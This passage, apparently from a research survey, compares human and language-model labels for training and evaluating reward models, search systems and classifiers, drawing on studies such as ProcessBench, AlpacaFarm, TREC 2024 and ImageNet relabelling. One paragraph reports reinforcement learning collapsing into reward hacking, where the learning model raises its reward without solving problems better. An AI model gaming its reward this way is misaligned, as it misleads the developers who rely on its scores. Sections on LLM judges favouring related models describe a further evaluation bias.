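| LLM judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 64.9% | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

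Reward models trained on the new Monte Carlo labels do better at best-of-eight selection than those trained on the LLM judge's labels or the human labels, but on ProcessBench the order is reversed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the labels measure. A Monte Carlo label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and best-of-eight selection also checks only the answer. Both favour a solution that contains a mistake but reaches the right answer, whereas the experts mark the mistake.

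Solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps are rare for easy problems and common for hard ones. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of solutions with correct answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The scores follow the same pattern, with Monte Carlo labels giving the best result on GSM8K, where a right answer nearly always means right steps, and falling far behind human labels on olympiad problems. The mix of training problems may contribute to the GSM8K result, since the human-labelled set, PRM800K, contains only MATH problems.

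Zhang and colleagues also compared models on just the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. The model trained on human labels located the error in 38.2% of them on average, against 3.8% for the one trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels. Four other public reward models gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually states the answer, so these models were in effect grading answers.

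Besides being too lenient, the Monte Carlo labels also lead to many sound solutions being rejected. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on the new Monte Carlo labels accepts only 54.4% of sound solutions, compared with 86.3% for the model trained on human labels and 95.4% for the one trained on the LLM judge's labels. This would be expected if many correct steps got a 0 because the continuations failed.

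### How strong the reversal is

This reversal is much weaker evidence than the one with digits. The two tests differ in task as well as label source, since one involves choosing among eight solutions and the other finding an error in a single solution. The human-labelled training set also covers fewer solutions and a narrower range of problems, which makes the human labels' lead on ProcessBench more impressive but their deficit on best-of-eight selection hard to interpret. Only the LLM judge and the new Monte Carlo procedure labelled the same solutions. Their ranking does reverse, with Monte Carlo ahead by 0.6 points on best-of-eight selection and behind by 6.4 on ProcessBench.

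The average best-of-eight scores all fall within one percentage point of each other. More than two-thirds of Monte Carlo's lead over human labels comes from one of the seven collections, Minerva Math, where Monte Carlo labels score 41.9% and human labels 37.1%. The lead averages about 0.4 points across the other six. The reversal also depends on which Monte Carlo labels are used, because human labels beat those from *Math-Shepherd* on both tests.

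None of these reward models was useful for choosing answers, either. Taking the most common of the eight answers, with no reward model, gives 66.2%. How the step scores are combined also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on Monte Carlo labels choose answers better when only the last step's score counts, because that score estimates the chance of success. Multiplying the scores, or taking the lowest, works better for models trained on human or LLM-judge labels. The comparison multiplied the scores for every model, so its scoring rule did not favour the models trained on Monte Carlo labels.

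### Keeping only the labels that two sources agree on

Zhang and colleagues then combined two kinds of synthetic label with a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if Monte Carlo estimation and an LLM judge place the first error at the same step. In the pen example, a judge that spotted the discount mistake would disagree with the hard labels, so the filter would drop that solution. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. On ProcessBench, the model trained on the solutions it kept did about as well as the one trained on all the LLM judge's labels, and far better than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels.

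A larger version, trained on about 1.5 million filtered examples, scored 67.6% on best-of-eight selection and 73.5 on ProcessBench. It beat majority voting on best-of-eight selection and the model trained on human labels on both tests. Unlike the students in the previous section's applied studies, it also outperformed its labeller on human test labels: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge used in the filter, scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted to find the errors directly. However, it had nearly six times as many examples as the model trained on human labels, so the result doesn't show that a filtered label is more useful for training than a human one.

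The filtered model finds 53.9% of the errors in solutions with right answers, more than the model trained on human labels, and still chooses better answers. A reward model can therefore be strict about steps without losing accuracy on best-of-eight selection, which limits how far strictness can explain the reversal.

Hard and soft labels performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better on both tests afterward. In the digit study, by contrast, human soft labels did better than hard ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either right or wrong, so a fractional label adds noise. Eight continuations also give only a rough estimate of a step's chance of success. If the true chance is 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 8), or about 18 percentage points.

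The two kinds of soft label measure different things. In the digit study, the spread of votes reflected how people read the image, which the human test labels also measured. The share of successful continuations depends heavily on how hard the rest of the problem is. Suppose two of eight continuations succeed after a correct step in a hard problem, and six of eight succeed after a wrong step in an easy one. The soft labels, 0.25 and 0.75, rank the wrong step above the correct one. The hard labels are both 1, which is right for the correct step, and the consensus filter may remove the mislabeled wrong step. This would explain why hard labels did better than soft labels only after filtering. Requiring more than one successful continuation for a label of 1 made results worse on both tests.

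### Repairing Monte Carlo labels

Later work tries to correct the labels instead of discarding them. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with expert labels on ProcessBench. Labels that put the first error too early came mostly from questions that the model writing the continuations could rarely solve. For a strong mathematical model, labels that put the error too late came mostly from questions the model usually solved, because it could repair the mistake.

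Their method therefore selects questions that the model usually solves. It gives each of the steps just before the estimated first error a soft label, which is the share of continuations from that step that succeed divided by the model's success rate on the whole question, capped at 1. If the model solves a question 80% of the time and half its continuations from a step succeed, the label is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Steps further from the error keep hard labels. Soft labels can evidently help when the error's location is uncertain.

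This raised F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1. The reward model trained on 197,000 synthetic examples beat one trained on PRM800K on both ProcessBench and best-of-eight selection. This comparison is fairer than the one by Zhang and colleagues, because the synthetic examples also use MATH problems and are fewer than the human-labeled ones. However, Ding and colleagues studied the label errors on ProcessBench before designing the method, so their ProcessBench score may be somewhat inflated.

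In January 2026, Xie and colleagues measured how often hard Monte Carlo labels match human step labels. Agreement was only 61% to 67% across the seven models that wrote the continuations for the Monte Carlo labels. Larger models were no better, as a general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63% and a math model with 1.5 billion reached 67%.

To correct the labels, they had an LLM judge read the successful continuations and counted a continuation as a failure if the model openly revised the step in question. They then trained the reward model on the corrected labels and used it to rescore every step. Where the score differed sharply from the label, they replaced the label with the score, and then started training again. The table shows the effect of each stage.

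| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Monte Carlo, self-corrections removed | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| The same, revised during training | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The two scores rise together, which again suggests that the two tests conflict only when labels are poor. Majority voting reaches 75.8% on the same problems, so even the best version barely improves on that.

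A reward model can also be trained without human step labels or known answers. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) placed a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and used the probability a language model gave each sign to estimate where the first error was. Scoring several solutions together made the estimates more reliable, and they then trained a reward model to reproduce them. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was about 48, compared with 37 for the same language model judging each solution alone. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that the best supervised models may still be better at locating errors.

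The label source made almost no difference to best-of-eight selection. Their model scored 60.1%, an otherwise matching model trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 60.0%, and eight other reward models scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. Results on Minerva Math, which accounted for most of the Monte Carlo lead in the earlier comparison, varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2.2 points.

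The two matched reward models differed more in reinforcement learning. Training with the human-labelled model often collapsed into reward hacking, where the learning model raises its score without solving problems better. This happened less often with the unsupervised reward model. The smallest learning model averaged about 47% on three mathematics tests with the unsupervised reward model and 46% with the human-labelled one, though the latter figure comes from a checkpoint before the collapse. Those tests check only final answers, not whether people would find the reasoning sound.

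*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low F1 on ProcessBench for a model trained on automatically inferred pseudo-labels, and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for finding errors.

### Simulated preferences in AlpacaFarm

Most preference labels, unlike answers to mathematics problems, cannot be checked against a known answer. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether developers could use simulated preferences to choose a training method. It compared six methods that learn from pairwise choices, including PPO (a form of reinforcement learning) and best-of-n selection. Each method was trained twice on pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions, once with simulated preferences and once with crowdworkers' preferences. Simulated annotators judged the models trained on simulated preferences, and people judged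 those trained on human preferences. Each model's score was the share of its answers preferred to those of a fixed reference model.

The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order. That figure includes existing models such as GPT-4, for which only the judges changed. Without these models, the correlation is 0.94. With six methods, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise identical order gives that value.

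Dubois and colleagues deliberately made their simulated annotators inconsistent. They created 13 from different language models and prompts, and reversed a random 25% of the annotators' training preferences. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people on 65% of pairs but didn't reproduce the effects of training on human feedback. The difference was clearest in over-optimisation, where a model's reward keeps rising after the quality of its answers has stopped improving.

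The evaluation omits the random reversals because they don't change the ranking of models. They are the uniform error described earlier, which halves every lead when there are two options and a 25% error rate. A model that wins 60% of comparisons would win 55% after the reversals.

The correlation covers only the diagonal of the two-by-two table, where training and test preferences come from the same source. It shows that a developer working entirely in simulation would have chosen nearly the same method as one working entirely with people, but not how well a model trained on simulated preferences satisfies people or whether training on human preferences would have produced a better one. The methods within each ranking also shared a label source, as did the hardware classifiers that kept their order in *E-Waste-Bench*.

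### AI and human preferences tested on human choices

Few recent studies train reward models on both human and model preferences and test them on human choices. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, did so with data from Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. They had Gemini 3 Flash choose between the same pairs of responses as the users, and it agreed with them 68% of the time. They then trained small reward models on 45,000 human choices, on 110,000 choices by Gemini, or on both. They tested these models on 547 human choices on demanding, specialised prompts from Arena.

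They report the loss on each human choice:

loss = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here r₁ is the reward model's score for the response the person preferred, and r₂ is its score for the other one. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and falls to 0.31 when the preferred response scores one point higher.

With ordinary training, human labels gave the lowest loss, even though there were fewer than half as many of them. Training on Gemini's labels alone did poorly, and adding them to the human labels didn't help. This is clear evidence against treating the two sources as interchangeable, although the human training and test labels come from the same community of users, which favours training on human labels. Loss is also higher for confident mistakes, so a reward model trained on Gemini's choices could have a higher loss just because it is overconfident, without choosing the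 wrong response more often.

The result changed when Driss and colleagues weighted the training examples using 3,000 other human choices on specialised prompts, a small set that matched the test. They raised the weight of examples that reduced the loss on those choices and lowered the weight of the rest. Training on Gemini's labels alone then came much closer to training on human labels, and training on the mixture did better than training on human labels alone.

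In the same study, Driss and colleagues tested whether learned weights transfer to a ranking task. They used a reward model to score responses from many language models, then compared the order of the average scores with the order from human votes. Ordinary training on 92,000 pairs gave a Spearman correlation of 0.648. When they learned a weighting rule from 50,000 pairs, based on the text of the prompt and the responses, and applied it to all 92,000, the correlation rose to 0.915. Reward models trained on the same preference data can therefore rank systems quite differently depending on how much each example counts. The experiment didn't replace human labels with AI ones, so it can't show whether a ranking holds when the label source changes.

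How closely AI preferences match human ones also depends on how the model is asked. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had language models either score two responses separately or choose between them directly. On a test of harmlessness, GPT-4 agreed with people on 79% of pairs when it gave scores and 56% when it chose. On a test of helpfulness, agreement was about 74% with either method. The paper also reports higher win rates for chatbots trained with AI scores than for those trained with AI choices, but GPT-4-Turbo judged those comparisons, so they fill only the synthetic column of the two-by-two table.

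Some of the strongest reward models combine label sources. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes models that achieved leading results on seven benchmarks after training on 26 million preference pairs that people and AI curated together. These results show that a mixture can work well, but not how much each source contributed.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also combines human and model input. A language model labeled real conversations with chatbots by classifying how satisfied each user's next message seemed. Peng and colleagues compared two reward models trained on these labels with eight others, using human choices for one test and objectively correct answers for another. Athene-RM-8B came first of the ten on human choices and eighth on correctness. Their own larger model came fifth on human choices and first on correctness. Across all ten, the rank correlation between the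 two tests is about 0.03, so a reward model's rank on one barely predicts its rank on the other. The source of the test labels may explain only part of this reordering, because the scores on each test lie within about five points of each other and the tests have different formats. In the human test, the reward model chooses between two responses, while in the correctness test it picks the best of many.

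## Rankings of systems judged by people and by language models

Other research keeps the systems fixed and changes only who judges them, which compares two cells in the same row of the two-by-two table. Most of it concerns search engines, because people have graded search results for decades and language models can now grade them from the same instructions.

### How a search test ranks systems

The best-known tests take place at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises. Every team gets the same queries, called topics, and the same collection of text passages. For each topic, a team's system returns a ranked list of passages, and the full set of lists is called a run. Assessors then grade the passages near the top of the lists by how well they answer the query. These grades, called relevance judgements, are the test labels.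 In 2024 the grades ranged from 0, for a passage unrelated to the query, to 3, for a passage that is devoted to it and contains at least part of an answer.

A common score for a run is nDCG@20. It adds up credit for the first 20 passages, with more credit for higher grades and less for lower positions, and divides the total by the highest total any ordering could reach. Runs are ranked by their average score over all topics.

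To compare the order from human judgements with the order from a language model's judgements, researchers usually take every pair of systems and calculate Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The share of pairs that swap order is (1 − τ)/2, so a tau of 0.8 means 10% of pairs swap. Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *NORMASTCU*, follow a convention that treats rankings as equivalent when tau is at least 0.9 and noticeably different when it is below 0.8.

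Tau gives every pair of systems the same weight, so it is a weak test of whether two rankings agree on the best system. Suppose people rank five systems A, B, C, D, E and a language model ranks them B, A, C, D, E. Nine of the ten pairs keep their order, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Tau would also be 0.8 if the language model had swapped only D and E, which matters much less to anyone looking for the best system. The problem grows with the number of systems. With 77 systems there are 2,926 pairs, so swapping the top two leaves tau above 0.999.

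### Close agreement across 77 runs

The main evidence that a language model can replace human assessors comes from TREC 2024. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) compared two sets of judgements for 77 runs from 19 teams. Professional assessors graded passages for 27 topics. GPT-4o graded passages for the same topics on the same scale, using UMBRELA, a public tool that reproduces a method used at Microsoft Bing. The topics came from recent Bing searches, so GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen human judgements of them in training.

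| Measure | Tau between average scores | Average tau within one topic |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Recall@100 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Recall@100 is the share of the known relevant passages that appear in a run's first 100 results. When scores are averaged over topics, the two rankings are close on all three measures, and Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that automatic judgements can replace manual ones for comparing runs.

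Agreement within a single topic is much weaker, especially on nDCG@20. Averaging over topics helps because errors may favour one system on one topic and a different system on the next. When Upadhyay and colleagues drew random samples of nine topics, the tau for nDCG@20 fell from 0.89 to 0.77 on average. But averaging can't remove an error that favours the same system on every topic.

GPT-4o was also more lenient than the assessors. It called 108 passages per topic irrelevant, compared with 172 for the assessors. Some of its higher grades came from inferences that the assessor did not accept. For a query about how Marius changed the Roman Empire, it gave top marks to a list of quiz clues that described Marius without naming him, while the assessor marked the list irrelevant. Assessors also made mistakes, as when one gave top marks to a passage about Ashkenazi Jewish (Eastern European) heritage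 for a query about cancer rates on "the east coast".

Leniency alone doesn't reorder systems if it raises all their scores by similar amounts. Only one person judged each topic, so the study can't show how an average tau of 0.55 within a topic compares with ordinary disagreement between human judges.

### Disagreement about the best systems

Any judge can easily place clearly bad runs last, which raises tau. To account for this, Clarke and Dietz (2024) reanalysed the TREC data in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. Without the 15 lowest-ranked systems, tau for the other 60 was about 0.84. Among the 20 systems that people ranked highest, it was 0.51, which means about a quarter of the pairs were in the opposite order. The assessors ranked GPT-4o's top run fifth, and GPT-4o ranked theirs sixth.

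Some of this drop would probably occur between any two judges, because the best systems have similar scores and, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge, 27 topics are too few to separate them reliably. Without a second set of human judgements, no one can tell how much of the disagreement comes from using a language model. But a researcher who claims to have beaten the best existing system needs a judge that can separate the top few, and these data don't show that GPT-4o can.

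Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, examined five earlier years of TREC data with judgements by GPT-4. They used a version of tau that penalises swaps near the top more heavily. For runs scored by NDCG, ordinary tau was 0.80 to 0.90 and the top-weighted version was slightly lower, at 0.77 to 0.85. The drop was larger for runs scored by average precision, which treats each passage as simply relevant or not, with tau at 0.62 to 0.85 and the weighted version at 0.49 to 0.72. GPT-4's judgements identified the leading systems well in some years and poorly in others. A third measure, which concentrates on the first few places, was above 0.9 for NDCG in two of the years and below 0.6 in two others.

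Otero and colleagues also tested whether human and GPT-4 labels lead to the same conclusions about which differences between systems are statistically significant. With equal numbers of topics for each judge and systems scored by NDCG, 36% to 67% of the pairs without a significant difference on human labels had one on GPT-4 labels, which they counted as false positives. The GPT-4 labels reproduced 83% to 94% of the significant differences found with human labels.

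These rates overstate the effect of the judge because the people and GPT-4 judged different topics. Some pairs would have gained or lost significance even if people had judged both sets. A comparison of two human-judged samples of topics would show how often that happens, but the study doesn't include one.

### When the judge is also a ranker

A program that grades passages for relevance can also rank them, so a team could build the judge, or something like it, into its own system. Clarke and Dietz describe a run that a team submitted to TREC 2024 to test this. The team pooled the top results of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them with a different prompt from UMBRELA's, and had it compare the best ones in pairs. The run ranked fifth under the automatic judgements and 28th under the human ones.

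Using a language model this way can also improve a system's ranking on human judgements. When the same team re-sorted the organisers' baseline run by a language model's grades, the run rose from ninth to fourth place on those judgements. The objection is that the automatic score no longer measures the size of the improvement.

To test what would happen if every team did this, Clarke and Dietz re-sorted all the submitted runs by UMBRELA's own grades. Scores on human judgements consistently rose, but the human and UMBRELA rankings of the systems agreed less. Tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems, 0.44 among the top 20 and −0.40 among the top five, where the two rankings ordered seven of the ten pairs differently. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's judgements but only 0.68 to 0.72 on human ones. Re-sorting also makes the systems more alike, which would lower tau between any two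 judges, but this similarity can't explain the gap of more than 0.2 between the two sets of scores.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, by Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) at Google DeepMind, shows that the order of two kinds of ranker can reverse depending on whether people or language models supply the test labels. Balog and colleagues took the first 100 passages that a keyword search found for each topic and re-sorted them in 13 ways. Seven of the rankers used language models. The other six were "oracles" built from the human judgements: a perfect ordering and five versions with deliberate errors. They scored all 13 against people's grades and against grades from several Gemini models. The table gives some of the nDCG@10 scores for the 2019 topics.

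| Ordering | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, trained to rank passages | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing passages in pairs | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Perfect oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Oracle with the first and last results exchanged | 0.803 | 0.836 |

The perfect oracle leads the Gemini-based ranker by 0.145 on human labels and trails it by 0.083 on Gemini's labels. Balog and colleagues interpret this as a strong bias towards rankers based on language models. However, the oracle must win on human labels because it sorts by those same labels, and an ordering sorted by Gemini's labels would likewise win on Gemini's. The oracle resembles a model that has learned its label source perfectly, so the result shows how much the ranking of systems can change with the label source, but not which ordering users would prefer.

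The order of the seven rankers based on language models is much more stable. Their published scores give a tau between people and Gemini 1.5 Pro of 0.81 for 2019 and 0.71 for 2020, compared with 0.08 and 0.14 for all the orderings together. This fits the source-gap identity, in which systems with similar gaps keep their order. One exception is the ranker based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model related to the judge. In 2020 it came third of the seven on human labels and first on Gemini 1.5 Pro's. In both years, Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels also put it significantly ahead of a ranker based on FLAN-UL2, while human labels showed no significant difference.

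The style of the text doesn't seem to be the cause. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the rewritten ones no higher overall.

This kind of favouritism is much smaller among systems that teams actually submitted. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) used TREC data from 2023 to estimate how much a system's score rises when GPT-4 judges it instead of a person. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between queries, NDCG rose by about 0.21 for systems without GPT or T5 components. GPT-based systems gained a further 0.02, which was not statistically significant. Mean average precision rose by 0.07 for systems without those components, and GPT-based systems gained a further 0.03, which was significant.

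### Leniency and the choice of measure

Lenient grading is common among smaller models too. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters grade passages from TREC. The models gave 45% to 67% of passages a higher grade than people had, and 5% to 12% a lower one. Their confidence was nearly as high for wrong grades as for right ones, so it could not be used to find the wrong ones.

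The models did better at choosing between two passages that people had graded differently, as long as their choice didn't depend on the order of the passages. Reversing the order changed the choice in 24% to 45% of cases. When the choice stayed the same, it matched the human preference 85% to 93% of the time.

One result from Yu and colleagues suggests how leniency could affect a ranking of search systems, though they didn't rank any themselves. Shortening a passage without changing its meaning tended to lower its grade, and lengthening a poor passage tended to raise its grade. A judge that grades this way could favour a system that returns long passages, and the advantage would recur from topic to topic.

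*NORMASTCU* shows that the size of a judge's errors poorly predicts the rankings it produces. Fernandes and colleagues collected 46 queries about the rules and decisions of Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Four of the court's auditors graded 812 query-document pairs from 0 to 2, and the rounded average of their grades became the human reference. Three language models then graded the same pairs, each with two prompts. The table gives the tau between the reference ranking of 15 search systems and the ranking each judge produced alone.

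| Measure | Language models | Individual auditors |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.54–0.94 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.83–0.94 | 0.77–0.92 |
| Precision at 10 | 0.79–0.87 | 0.67–0.90 |
| Recall at 10 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.16–0.92 |

Mean reciprocal rank depends only on how high the first relevant document appears. Precision at 10 is the share of the first ten results that are relevant, and recall at 10 is the share of all relevant documents that appear there. The language models often passed the 0.9 threshold on the first two measures but never on the last two. Fernandes and colleagues note that each query has only about 6.5 relevant documents, so one document entering or leaving the first ten can change that query's precision or recall considerably. With 15 systems, the difference between a tau of 0.85 and one of 0.92 is about four swapped pairs, so the measures do differ in these data,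 but not by much.

DeepSeek-V3.2 with a simple prompt had the smallest bias, grading documents 0.08 points above the human average, and its tau on nDCG@10 was 0.81. The Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4, when asked to explain its grade, graded 0.52 points too high on average but had a higher tau of 0.92.

The table suggests that a language model can be a safer judge than a single expert, though the evidence is clearer on mean reciprocal rank than on nDCG@10. On mean reciprocal rank, four of the six model-and-prompt combinations beat every auditor, even though the auditors' own grades went into the reference. On nDCG@10, the language models' advantage depends on two auditors who each left more than a tenth of the pairs ungraded. The other two auditors reached 0.92 and 0.94, as good as the best language models. Eight of the 15 systems were versions of the same keyword search, so the result may not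 carry over to a more varied group of systems.

### How shared mistakes inflate a score

A judge can also favour a system because both make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied shared mistakes using multiple-choice questions with known answers. In one set of results, 71 language models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

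More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for models having the same developer or design. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would tend to be marked wrong on the same questions.

Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge and marked the others against its answers. By the source-gap identity, a model gains a point for each of the judge's mistakes it repeats and loses one for each question it gets right and the judge gets wrong. In the invented example below, the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks three other models.

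| Model | Right where the judge is right | Right where the judge is wrong | Same wrong answer as the judge | True accuracy | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 55 | 5 | 9 | 60% | 64% |
| Strong model | 75 | 10 | 6 | 85% | 81% |
| Judge's relative | 76 | 2 | 16 | 78% | 92% |

When the judge and either the weak or the strong model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Scoring against the judge's labels raises the weak model's score by 4 points and lowers the strong model's by 4, which narrows the gap between them from 25 points to 17 but does not change their order. The model related to the judge repeats nearly all of the judge's mistakes and overtakes the strong model.

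Kim and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, underrated more accurate ones, and in some cases greatly overrated models from their own provider. They recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against correct answers. Their test is harsher than many uses of LLM judges because it uses a fixed answer key, so a judge has no chance to read another model's answer and recognise it as better than its own.

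A system can also acquire the judge's mistakes through its training data. Li and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "preference leakage" for cases where the judge is related to the model that generated a student's training data. The judge may be the same model or another from its family. The simplest case is Model S in the two-by-two table, which has a source gap of 12 points.

Choosing a judge from another company reduces the problem but is unlikely to remove it. In the two sets of multiple-choice results, sharing a developer raised the rate of identical errors by only about 2 percentage points in one and 7 in the other, after adjusting for the models' accuracy. Most of the overlap therefore also occurs between models from different companies, so a student that has learned one model's mistakes may still get credit for them from another.

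### A case where the label source made little difference

Changing the judge had a small effect in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, which introduces CAP, an automatic score for free-form answers. CAP rewrites a reference answer and a candidate answer as statements and uses a language-understanding model to estimate whether each follows from the other. To test CAP, the researchers sorted answers into eight classes, from exact matches to contradictions, and measured how well the scores followed that order.

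A developer with only synthetic labels would have slightly underestimated how well CAP ranks answers. On 1,638 answers with both kinds of label, the Spearman correlation between CAP's scores and the order of the classes was 0.669 with synthetic labels and 0.699 with human ones. CAP put the better of two answers first in 85% of pairs according to synthetic labels and 87% according to human ones.

Three things help explain the small change. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote each answer to fit a given class, so the synthetic label is the class it was asked to write for, not its judgement of an unfamiliar answer. Cohen's kappa between the two label sources was 0.78, and many of the disagreements were between neighbouring classes, which barely affect a rank correlation. CAP's main component had also learned from other data, so it had little chance to pick up errors from the labeller.

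The researchers didn't score the rival methods against the human labels, so they can't rule out a change in the ranking. A reversal is unlikely, though, because on the larger synthetic test set CAP's correlation was 0.60 and its closest rival's was 0.27.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested language models on choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Expert opinion is the only available standard for this task, whereas relevance judgements and exam answers are fairly easy to check. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

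Baig and colleagues estimate agreement among experts at only 53% before the discussions and 68% afterwards for scores given with strong confidence. They kept only confident preferences with a gap of at least two points, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77%. The models were therefore tested on pairs that experts found relatively clear. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice on 60% of pairs, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance.

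With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably. It does suggest Fable 5 falls short of the experts. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were then among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The human standard also has limits. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. More time might change both the researchers' preferences and the models' scores.

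The contrast with search evaluation comes partly from averaging. A search system's score combines thousands of grades, so many individual errors cancel out. Choosing between two proposals is a single decision, so there are no other decisions to offset an error.

### What a change of judge can't show about training labels

All of these studies compared finished systems that differed in many ways at once. Two search runs, for example, may use different language models, training data and prompts. A high tau shows that a judge largely preserves the order of those systems, but it doesn't show whether any of them would have been better with human training labels. Testing that would require the full two-by-two design, with identical rankers trained on each kind of relevance judgement.

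Tau can also be high even when the judge misranks the systems most likely to benefit from synthetic test labels. Few runs at TREC 2024 used a component that resembled it, so most of the pairs used to calculate the tau of 0.89 had no special connection to the judge. People ranked one run 28th, and GPT-4o ranked it fifth. If the other 76 runs had kept their order, this rise of 23 places would have swapped 23 of the 2,926 pairs and lowered tau by less than 0.02. A training method that taught a system to imitate the judge could produce a rise of the same size with little effect on tau.

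## Studies that test the human labels themselves

A model may score lower on human test labels than on synthetic ones because the human labels are wrong. If the synthetic labels are right where the two conflict, the model loses points for correct answers, and the gap between its two scores measures the annotators' errors. Several research teams have checked the human labels of well-known tests to see how often they are wrong and whether correcting them changes the ranking of systems.

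### Errors in well-known test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) searched ten widely used collections of images, text and audio for label errors. A classifier trained on each collection flagged items whose label conflicted with its own predictions. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged item, or a random sample of them in the two largest collections, and saw both the existing label and the classifier's alternative. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five accepted the existing label. On average, the workers confirmed errors in 51% of the flagged items, and the average error rate across the collections was at least 3.3%. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST and about 6% for ImageNet, a set of 50,000 test photographs in 1,000 classes.

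The true rates are probably higher, because the classifier misses some errors. When experts reviewed ImageNet photographs that the classifier had not flagged, they found a problem with 16% of the labels, though in more than half of those cases the problem was only that the photograph showed two classes.

Correcting the errors left the overall rankings of 34 ImageNet models and 13 CIFAR-10 models unchanged. On ImageNet, the workers agreed on a new label for only 1,428 photographs, about 2.9% of the set, so the correction could change the margin between two models by at most about 6 points. But on those photographs alone, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, fell from first place on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

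Some reversal is unavoidable on these photographs, since a model can match only one of the two labels, but that doesn't explain why the larger networks matched the wrong label more often. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that these networks had learned systematic labelling errors, which raise their scores against the original test labels. The choice of photographs may exaggerate the effect, because a ResNet-50 flagged them and proposed the new labels, and similar networks would tend to predict the same labels.

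The researchers removed correctly labelled photographs at random to imitate a test set with more errors. Once 9% of the remaining photographs were mislabelled, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. Developers who collect their own data may well have error rates that high.

A later study, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), relabelled ImageNet completely, using seven trained annotators to mark every object that stands out in each photograph. It found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the photographs showed several classes. When scored on the new labels instead of the original ones, networks trained on ImageNet's own training labels gained at most 1.2 points of accuracy, models that learned to match images with text gained 2 to 3, and multimodal language models gained 5 to 6.

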